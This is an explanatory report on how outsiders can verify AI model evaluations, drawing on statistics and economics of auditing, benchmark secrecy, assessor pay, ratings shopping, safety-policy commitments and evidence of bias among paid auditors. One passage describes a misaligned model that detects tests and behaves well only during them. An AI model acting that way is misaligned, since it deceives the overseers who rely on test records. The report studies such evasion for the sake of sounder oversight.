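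Outsiders who cannot inspect a service's servers can use a statistical test to compare the text it returns with what the promised model would write. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that checks for responses that would be unusual for the promised model under any normal setting. Its dataset contains 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services that offered two models of about 30 billion parameters. The test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a service secretly used another model for a tenth of its answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

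An alarm from such a test justifies investigation but doesn't prove cheating. If one service in 20 cheats in this way, then at those error rates only about 34% of the services that set off an alarm would be cheating. A second alarm would raise this to 84%, but only if the two errors were independent. They might not be, because an honest service with an unusual set-up might trigger both alarms.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also spot specially constructed test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so it favours tests that resemble normal use. Such methods are easiest to apply to models that anyone can download, because the checker needs a genuine copy for comparison. They are better at detecting a different model than a small change to the same one, so they could miss a weakened safeguard.

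### Public and private questions

Outsiders can check public test questions, but developers can also train on them. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite a study in which researchers wrote new school maths problems to match a well-known public set. Accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems for some model families, which suggests that those models had partly learned the old questions.

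Private questions avoid this, but then outsiders have to trust whoever wrote the questions and marked the answers. Jan Christian Blaise Cruz and Alham Fikri Aji also report that researchers removed faulty questions from the same public set. Two models had made the same number of errors on the original set, but one made eight times as many as the other on the corrected version. Outsiders could not have found those faults if the test had been secret.

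*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends keeping the questions private and making the design public. For example, the owner of the SAT, an American university admissions test, keeps current questions secret but publishes what the test covers and how well it predicts university grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy because a developer's servers can record every question, while a student remembers only a few.

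Assessors and developers may each need information that the other wants to protect. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. An assessor may need the model's internal values, a version without safeguards, or the training data to check whether the model had memorised an answer. The developer wants to protect its weights, design and safeguards. The assessor wants to hide its questions and methods so that the developer cannot train for them, but the developer may need those details to contest or fix a finding.

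The sealed area in *Attestable Audits* can protect both the developer and the tester when the test is a fixed program that releases one score. It is less suitable for exploratory testing, in which the tester reads each answer before choosing the next question. The tester learns more about the model with every answer, and the developer would need to see the questions to check the tester's work.

### Sealed examinations and random draws

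Cruz and Aji propose an occasional examination whose questions stay secret only until it ends. The organisers publish the rules in advance but withhold the questions and even their types. They encrypt the questions and publish a fingerprint of the encrypted file. Developers then submit their final models, and one team runs them all with the same software. Afterwards the organisers release the questions and scoring code, so that outsiders can repeat the test and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody changed the questions.

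Publishing the questions after an evaluation would make the tasks and the scoring much easier to check. It would do less to identify the model, because the developer of a closed model would only have to promise to keep the same version running on its own servers. Publication could also be dangerous in fields such as biology, where evaluators might have to release the questions only to reviewers with security clearance.

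Secret questions can also change what developers build. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, models an evaluator who cares about many tasks but knows only some of them. If the evaluator announces a fixed list, the developer gains nothing by training for anything else. If the evaluator will draw one task at random from a secret pool, the developer does best to train for everything it thinks the pool might contain. That can include a danger that the developer knows about and the evaluator doesn't, as long as the developer suspects that the evaluator knows about it.

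The incentive is strongest when the developer's guess about the pool matches the real importance of the tasks. The loss to society is at most 4 × B × D, where B is the largest gap between any two models' scores on one task and D measures how wrong the guess is, from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (completely wrong).

However, a single task gives a very noisy score. Drawing k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it also reveals k tasks to the developer in each round. If the developer starts with the right guess and there are N tasks in total, the loss after t rounds is at most 4B × kt / (kt + N). The table below applies these formulas to a monthly test with 1,000 possible tasks, scores between 0 and 1, and a standard deviation of 0.4 between tasks.

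| Tasks drawn each month | Typical error in the score | Upper limit on the loss after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.04 | No useful limit |

The formula gives 2.18 in the last row, but the loss can never exceed 1. The formula is only an upper limit, so real losses could be much smaller. Even so, a score precise enough to separate similar models can use up most of the guaranteed benefit of secrecy within a year. The evaluator has to keep finding and adding neglected kinds of task. New questions of the same kinds do not solve the problem, because the developer has learned which kinds to expect.

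Outsiders would also have to trust that the tasks were drawn at random. To let them check this, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of the numbered task pool, then use a public lottery to choose tasks from it.

### Looking and finding nothing

An assessor who reports finding no danger is making a claim about every prompt that nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind such a claim:

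- The assessor has thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real crime. A model might fail every test of breaking into software, for example, yet get into a company by deceiving an employee.
- The assessor has drawn out everything the model can do.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart think these assumptions may be justifiable for human misuse, because assessors can have better access to the model than criminals do, including to a version without safeguards. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own and may find methods no human has considered.

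Outsiders can verify how much testing an assessor did. If the records list 300 independent attempts and no successes, the success rate is unlikely to be above 1%, because a rate that high would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. But the rate could still be 0.1%, and a criminal who made 10,000 attempts at that rate would expect ten successes. The calculation also covers only the methods the assessor used, and a cleverer method could work every time.

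Comparing one team's findings with a second team's gives some idea of what both missed. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. If the teams searched independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, there would be about 20 in total, including six that neither team found. Some weaknesses are harder to find than others, so the true number is probably higher. A regulator could also hide a known ability in a practice model and see whether the assessor finds it. Success would show that the assessor is skilled, but not that they would find a kind of ability nobody has imagined.

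Even a complete and honest record can mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding model with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. If a misaligned model wrote insecure code 1% of the time, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 tests, so a perfect record would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. But a misaligned model that could detect tests would behave well in all of them, and a perfect record would leave the chance at 50%.

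The possibility matters even if it is fairly unlikely. Suppose one misaligned model in ten can recognise the tests. After 1,000 perfect results, the chance of misalignment is still about 9%, and a million more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it. Signed records and mathematical proofs would not help, because the model did give those answers. Assessors would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence that does not depend on its behaviour in tests.

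Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also requires judgements that cannot be settled from test records. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the defence is inadequate. In the hacking example, outsiders could confirm that the model scored 12% and that the developer had set the limit at 20%. Whether 20% was a sensible limit depends on how many people would misuse the model, what they could already do without it, and how much harm the public is willing to risk.

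## What must be promised before the results are known?

A developer that sets a 20% limit on hacking success before testing risks having its model fail. If it sets the limit after seeing a score of 12%, it can pick any number that lets the model through. It can remove this temptation by fixing the release rule in advance, and it can make similar promises about how it will pay the assessor and whether the findings will be published. But a promise may later require whoever made it to do something that no longer looks sensible. Economic theory helps to show when a promise is worth making despite that risk.

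### What each kind of pay rewards

Take the release example again, with release as the default and a test that costs 0.2 and yields evidence 70% of the time. Suppose the assessor cares only about money and effort, and that nobody can see whether they ran the test.

| Pay | Lowest payment that gets the test done | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No amount is enough | Turning up |
| Payment if the model is released | No amount is enough | Silence about danger |
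| Payment if the model is withheld | 0.65 | Alarms, true or false |
| Payment for any evidence, whichever way it points | 0.29 | Findings |

An assessor on a flat fee does best by skipping the test and reporting that they found nothing. Raising the fee doesn't help, since they collect it either way. But a flat fee favours neither verdict, and a developer or regulator can discourage skipped tests by asking for logs of the work. Paying the assessor when the model is released is worse, because they could only lose money by testing. Paying them when release is refused does get the test done, but they earn as much for a false alarm as for a true one.

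The evidence-based pay in Kim's contracts gives the assessor no reason to hide an unwelcome result, but someone has to define what counts as a finding. Suppose a company pays 10 for each confirmed way around a safeguard. A week spent on small variations of a known trick produces five of them, worth 50, while a week spent looking for a serious new weakness succeeds one time in five. The serious weakness must then pay at least 250, or assessors will work on the variations instead. The company also has to publish its pay scale in advance, because if it grades findings afterwards, it can call a serious one trivial to avoid a large payment.

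Pay for success can also reward poor work when the contract has no fixed end. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study customers who pay an AI provider for each completed task and cannot see which model did the work. In their data, an expensive model succeeds 61% of the time and costs 27.03 per attempt, while a cheap one succeeds 50% of the time and costs 8.05. If the customer stops after the first success, the provider receives one payment with either model, but expects to spend about 44 with the expensive model and 16 with the cheap one. An assessor who earns a single bounty for the first danger found similarly has reason to use the cheapest method that will eventually find one. Velasevic and colleagues propose tying payment to a running statistical test of whether the whole record looks like high-quality or low-quality work.

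### When a promise about the decision adds nothing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) proves that, under certain conditions, a regulator gets no more out of a developer by promising how it will respond to each kind of evidence.

In one example, a dean sets a professor's salary. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter could prove bad news and are worth 30. If the dean promises nothing in advance, professors with good news show it and receive 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean can't distinguish them from those with no evidence and pays both groups 50, their average value.

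The dean would like to separate these two groups. But professors will show bad news only if the dean promises them at least as much as professors who show nothing, even though those with bad news are worth half as much. If the dean's loss is the square of the error in the salary, the average loss without a promise is 150. Promising 55 for bad news and 50 for silence would lead professors to show every rejection letter, but it would raise the average loss to about 206. The best policy the dean could promise is the one the dean would have followed without a promise.

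Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several people with evidence and to other kinds of decision, including a simple yes or no. Their explanation goes through everyone whom the decision-maker might want to treat differently:

- If someone has already revealed everything, the decision-maker is responding as well as possible.
- If someone is better than the silent group they belong to, they would gladly prove it. They stay in the group because they have no proof, and a promise cannot supply it.
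- If someone is worse than their group, a promise could persuade them to confess, but only by rewarding them, and the decision-maker wanted the confession in order to give them less.

Hart and colleagues conclude that a court makes its verdicts less accurate when it promises to infer nothing from a defendant's silence. By the same reasoning, a regulator should remain free to hold a missing test result against a developer.

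The result rests on assumptions that do not all fit AI. Both papers assume that people already hold their evidence, cannot fake it, and can show all of it. Hart and colleagues also assume that everyone wants the highest reward whatever they know, and that people slightly prefer telling the whole truth when doing so does not lower their reward. In a variant of the example, a professor with bad news does not want too high a salary because of the duties that come with it. The dean can then do better by promising an inflated salary to anyone who shows nothing, because that professor will reveal the bad news to avoid it. Similarly, a developer that knows its model is dangerous might prefer restrictions to a full release that could end in an accident, and a regulator's promise could then lead it to disclose the danger.

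Ben-Porath and colleagues allow some people to want more and others less, but require each person's information to be independent of everyone else's. A developer and an outside assessor who test the same model will often find the same things, so the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also assumes that the evidence already exists, which is the assumption that matters most for AI.

### When someone has to go and find out

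*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows how a promise can help when investigation takes effort. Its example has three possible states and three possible actions, which could be full release, restricted release and refusal. Full release and refusal are each right with probability 3/8, and restricted release is right with probability 1/4. The decision-maker and the assessor each lose nothing if the decision is right, 4 if it is one step away from the right one, and 16 if it is two steps away. They agree on what to do once they know the facts, so the only problem is that the assessor alone bears the effort of investigating.

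Without an investigation, both prefer restricted release, which gives each of them an average loss of 3. An investigation would reduce that loss to 0, so the assessor will investigate only if it counts the effort as a loss of less than 3.

If the decision-maker rules out restricted release, an assessor who has not investigated must guess between the extremes and loses 7 on average. One who has investigated loses only 1 on average, because restricted release would have been right a quarter of the time. Investigation is now worth 6 to the assessor instead of 3. The ban reduces the two people's total loss, including effort, if the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of between 3 and 4. At 3.5, for example, the total is 5.5 with the ban and 6 without it.

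The ban works only if the decision-maker sticks to it. When the assessor reports that restricted release is right, both want to make an exception. An assessor who expects one can recommend that middle option without doing the work. Dezsö Szalay therefore limits his argument to settings where nobody can reopen the rule, such as a court that must convict or acquit. He also assumes that the assessor's pay can't depend on whether the advice proved correct, which is usually true of AI.

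Banning restricted release would make testing more diligent, but it would often rule out the best decision for a powerful model. Szalay also considers a milder rule, under which the assessor earns less for recommending the middle option. A regulator could get much of the same effect by requiring extra evidence for a restricted release, so that it is never the easiest option to recommend.

### When nobody can check the advice

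Promises can also matter when the assessor already knows the facts but cannot prove them. In *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) compare a decision-maker who can promise only the assessor's pay with one who can also promise the decision.

Let the right strictness of a model's safeguards be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The assessor knows this number but wants the safeguards stricter by a fixed amount, called the bias, which the decision-maker knows. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the chosen strictness and the strictness they prefer. Pay can depend on the advice or the decision, but not on the right strictness, because only the assessor can observe it.

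With a bias of 0.25 and no promises, the assessor's advice is worthless. The decision-maker can get honest advice by paying more for recommendations that go against the assessor's leaning, here for looser safeguards. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan show that large enough payments can make the assessor honest in every case, but that this is never worth the money. In this example, if the decision-maker can promise only payments, the best contract gets honest advice in at most a quarter of cases, those where the right safeguards are loosest, and the decision-maker pays nothing in the rest.

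Their formulas give the following average losses for the decision-maker, including any payments.

| What the decision-maker promises | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Pay only | 0.025 | 0.061 |
| To do whatever the assessor chooses, without pay | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Pay and the decision | 0.009 | 0.039 |

A promise about pay helps a little, and adding a promise about the decision helps much more. In the best arrangement, an assessor with a bias of 0.25 may choose any strictness up to 0.75 and earns extra for choosing a low one. When the bias is small, letting the assessor decide is almost as good.

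Few AI assessors would accept such a contract, since paying a safety tester to recommend looser safeguards looks like a bribe. That leaves promises about the decision, such as a rule that a developer will follow its assessor's recommendation within stated limits. The calculation assumes that the assessor learns the truth without effort. An assessor who has to work to learn it would also need a reason to do so.

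### Publishing only the best report

A developer can get a misleading endorsement from honest assessors by hiring several and publishing only the report it likes best. If each assessor has a 0.2 probability of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one of three independent assessors does so is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

Economists call this shopping and have studied it mainly in credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds choose among rating agencies. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) shows that published ratings can be too high even when every agency's rating is unbiased. Agencies agree on simple bonds, so an issuer gains nothing by asking several, but their ratings of a complicated bond differ, and the issuer can publish the highest, which overstates the bond's quality. More competition between agencies makes the problem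 worse because it gives the issuer more ratings to choose from. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are probably closer to the complicated case, since assessors have few settled methods and may reach different conclusions about the same model.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a market in which agencies may inflate ratings to win business and investors take ratings at face value. If the issuer sees the rating before deciding whether to buy it, the agency's fee is in effect a payment for good news. The proposed remedies include making the issuer pay before the agency proposes a rating and making every rating public. Both promises are needed, because upfront payment removes the agency's reward for inflating a rating, while publication stops the issuer from hiding a bad one.

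Advance registration applies the second remedy to AI. Before an assessor gets access to the model, the developer would publicly register the assessor's name, the model's fingerprint, the planned tests and the report's due date. If the report never appears, anyone can see from the register that it is missing.

To see what registration does, suppose that each assessor also passes a safe model with probability 0.8, and that before any test the model is safe with probability 0.6.

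| Assessors who pass the model | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| Two | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.86 |
| One | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.02 |

A developer that consults three assessors and publishes only the best result can show a favourable report in any of the first three rows. A reader who sees that report and knows how it was chosen would put the probability that the model is safe at 0.75. If the developer registers the assessments beforehand, readers can tell the rows apart, and a single pass out of three becomes evidence of danger. If readers count a missing report as a failure, the developer gains nothing by suppressing it.

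Registration also makes the extra assessors an advantage. If a decision-maker releases any model with at least one published pass, an unsafe model is released 48.8% of the time. If they require two passes out of three registered assessments, it is released 10.4% of the time, about half the rate for a single assessor.

A developer must register its assessors before they start work. Otherwise, it could try out assessors privately and register only those who were impressed. Assessors could prevent this by refusing to start until they are registered, though the developer could still rehearse with its own staff. Registration also doesn't help if the developer already knows which assessors are lenient, because it can register only them. Some gaps in the results have innocent causes, such as a test that ran out of time, so the register needs a place for assessors to explain them.

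### Fixing the bar for release

The release rule itself affects who bothers to apply. In *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016), Aleksey Tetenov considers a company that knows more than the regulator about its product and has to pay for a trial to win approval. Suppose a developer knows that its model is unsafe. It will still pay for a test if the chance of a false pass, multiplied by the value of approval, is greater than the cost. A regulator that promises to approve whatever passes can therefore keep such developers away by setting the false-pass rate at

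cost of the test / value of approval.

Tetenov estimates that this ratio is about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. It is much lower for a frontier model. If an evaluation costs $2 million and the launch is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate must be no higher than 0.2%. Few tests of dangerous capabilities could plausibly achieve that, because an assessor can miss so much. The cost of testing will not deter the developer of an unsafe model unless the test is far more expensive or far more reliable than those in use.

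In their work on principal-agent hypothesis testing, Stephen Bates and co-authors let the reward vary with the evidence. Velasevic and colleagues note that this work connects the best menu of such rewards to e-values, which are scores whose average is at most 1 if the product is bad. A test that passes 20% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones can award a score of 5 for a pass and 0 for a failure, because an unsafe model's average score is then 0.2 × 5 = 1. If a developer stakes $1 million on the test and approval is worth $5 million, it can expect to get back $1 million with an unsafe model, which only covers the stake, and $4 million with a safe one. A licence worth 100 times the stake would need a test that passes at most 1% of unsafe models. For AI, this suggests a series of wider releases, each with a stricter test.

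A promise can also protect the developer from a regulator that keeps raising its standard. Suppose again that an unsafe release is four times as bad as a needless refusal, so the regulator requires at least a 0.8 probability that the model is safe. In the release example, one favourable test is enough to meet that requirement. The test costs the developer 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.39, so it is worth running.

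Once the good result arrives, however, the regulator would be better off with a second one, and can press for it by treating its absence as a sign that the developer is hiding something. The developer would agree, because it has already paid for the first test and a second would cost 0.2 and succeed half the time. A developer that foresees this expects to spend 0.28 for a 0.20 chance of approval, so it runs no tests. Without evidence, the regulator refuses every model, at an average loss of 0.60. If it had promised beforehand to require only one favourable test, the loss would have been 0.49.

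This is a simple case of the problem in *Research and the Approval Process* (Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, 2019), which models a company that keeps gathering costly evidence until it wins approval or gives up. The paper compares arrangements that differ in who decides and who can make binding promises. If research is costly enough, society does best when the company decides, because a demanding evaluator would discourage too much research. Tests of AI models are cheap relative to the value of a launch, so this argument for leaving release decisions to developers is weak unless the shortage of skilled testers makes evidence much more expensive than it looks.

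In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are sincerely more optimistic about the risks of AI than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is. A tax on expected or actual harm then fails, because the regulator does not know how a given developer will respond to it. Under the best policy, the regulator first decides whether to allow an immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users, and then uses the trial results to permit or withdraw the model.

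In the model, larger trials are more likely to reveal the risks, but with diminishing returns. If a trial with 10,000 users would be certain to reveal them and the exponent in the formula is one half, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of doing so. The regulator needs the legal power to stop a release, but probably not much self-restraint, since at each stage it does what it would want to do anyway. The analysis assumes that whatever the trial reveals becomes public. If the developer ran the trial and could hide the results, the problem of selective disclosure would return. It must also be possible to withdraw the AI model after release, which rules out one whose weights anyone can download.

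### A promise that a company makes to itself

The best-known release rules in AI came from safety frameworks, in which a developer announces what it will do if its own models become dangerous. No regulator backed these rules. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time.

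Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reported that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also adds a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals, and Risk Reports, which outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest will examine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how the company selects these reviewers and what access they get.

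Anthropic told Business Insider that its reasons were competition and the lack of effective regulation, as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had also hoped that its policy would lead other developers to adopt similar ones and perhaps shape the law, but it said only part of this had happened.

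There is a real argument for an exception when a rival already sells an equally dangerous model. A pause would then cost the company just as much revenue but prevent less harm, because criminals could use the rival's model. But every developer can say the same about the others, so each release becomes the excuse for the next. The exception also depends on whether the two models are comparable, and the company that wants to release its model makes that judgement.

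In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. On this view, the damage extends beyond one policy to agreements between rivals, which require each to believe what the others promise.

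An Anthropic employee defended the revision in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

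Both sides can be right. A promise that its maker may rewrite at any time is not a commitment in the economist's sense, so the theory gives no reason to expect its maker to keep it once doing so is against the maker's interests. But people had relied on this promise, and they felt misled despite the warning in the text. The episode is a reason to ask who can change any given safety framework, how quickly, and whether anyone outside the company has to agree. Anthropic revised the policy three more times between April and the end of May 2026.

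The new arrangement relies more on public disclosure than on binding rules. Anthropic publishes its roadmap goals with target dates and keeps an archive of completed and changed goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for defeating its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that matched everything participants in its public bounty programme could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. Outsiders can check the date and wording of the goal, but the company itself judged whether it had met it.

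On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. So a developer can hold a model back without having promised to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, which suggests that investors did not see the pause as a serious sacrifice. A promise would matter more when holding back is expensive, and Anthropic can still end the pause whenever it chooses.

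Law can stop a developer from rewriting its policy at will, because only a legislature can change a statute. GovAI notes that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Statutes are also harder to correct, which is a serious drawback if the first version of the rule turns out to be wrong.

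## How much does payment bias assessors in other fields?

Economic models show in which direction an assessor's interests would bias their judgment, but not how biased real assessors are. Researchers have measured this bias in pollution control, criminal trials, accounting, finance and medicine. It varies greatly between settings, and payment is only one of its causes.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

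The most informative study took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

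*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit reports were still unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

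The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and chose about half of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which came from a central pool and not from the plant.
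- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at some of these plants too, without telling the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare auditors' honesty under the two systems. Their estimates for eight pollutants imply the following shares.

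| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Re-measured readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. If auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, a reading within the limit was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one.

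The pattern of the readings suggests deliberate falsification. Under the old rules, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the re-measured ones. Careless measurement would have scattered the readings, but these auditors reported figures low enough to pass and not so low as to look suspicious. Under the new rules, the share of auditors' readings in that range fell to 39%, still well above the colleges' 14%.

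In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported differently depending on which set applied. The change in reporting was therefore not simply due to better auditors joining the new system. Within the same firm, readings under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the colleges' measurement at each plant, finds a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

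### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

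The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They thought those readings were probably genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

Only the worst polluters responded to honest reports, because they were the only ones the regulator was likely to act against. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the plant with closure or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for pollution less than 1.5 times the limit.

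Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and had a benefit of $7,300. These estimates are tentative, mostly because they rely on assumptions about the harm that pollution does. The researchers also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Why nobody can credit a single reform

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the auditor's work. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some of them would probably fail alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if the money came from a pool. An auditor paid more but not checked could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. With checks alone, auditors who needed to be rehired would still benefit from a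 reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the laboratory work.

When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, but they had not randomised it. To explain the bonus, they showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, so the jump could partly reflect auditors learning that their accuracy was being checked.

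Audit firms whose readings had recently been checked by re-measurement became more accurate even at plants under the old rules, where the client still chose and paid them. Perhaps they had realised that anyone might be checked. If so, some of the benefit came from the risk of exposure rather than from who paid, but this evidence is also tentative.

The Gujarat result is better read as the combined effect of three changes: clients could no longer buy a result, lying became riskier, and accuracy became more profitable. It does not isolate the bias that client payment causes.

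### The same offender, scored for opposite sides

In American courts, opposing experts often reach opposite conclusions about the same person. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reviews field studies which found that psychologists assessing sex offenders tended to give scores that helped whichever side had hired them. This could be because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way (selection), or because experts come to favour the side that hired them (allegiance).

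*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that ruled out selection. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing offenders if they agreed to return a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned. A retired lawyer met them and talked about the case for 15 minutes, telling a random half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three main files. Only four guessed that the case was not real.

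The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations depending on the file and the tool. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which an offender who scores 30 or more is usually considered dangerous. Prosecution experts scored the three offenders about three points higher on average than defence experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement would have put the prosecution's score that far above the defence's in fewer than 3% of pairs. In research settings, two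 people who score the same offender come within two points of each other 92% of the time.

Both groups earned the same fee and neither had chosen its side, so the result cannot be explained by a difference in pay or by lawyers' choice of expert. Some experts may still have hoped for more work from the same lawyer, so the experiment does not entirely separate loyalty from self-interest. It also had no group working for a neutral party such as a judge, so the gap between the two sides does not show which of them had moved further from a disinterested score.

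The experts knew about the problem but thought it affected other people. After the researchers sent them the results, publicly employed experts thought private practitioners were the most vulnerable, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced experts.

### When selection and allegiance combine

Selection can still occur in practice even when an experiment rules it out. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court in a capital case. Of these, 68% would work for any of the three and 20% for none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. That 9% opposed the death penalty much more strongly than those who would work for any of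 the three.

Tess Neal's survey measured what psychologists said they would do, and only about a third of those she approached completed it. It still shows that experts can choose which side to work for based on their convictions, before anyone pays them. Lawyers then select further when they choose an expert, and the expert's allegiance to the side that hired them adds to both effects. AI assessors could sort themselves in the same way if those who fear the technology prefer to work for its critics and those who are relaxed about it prefer to work for developers.

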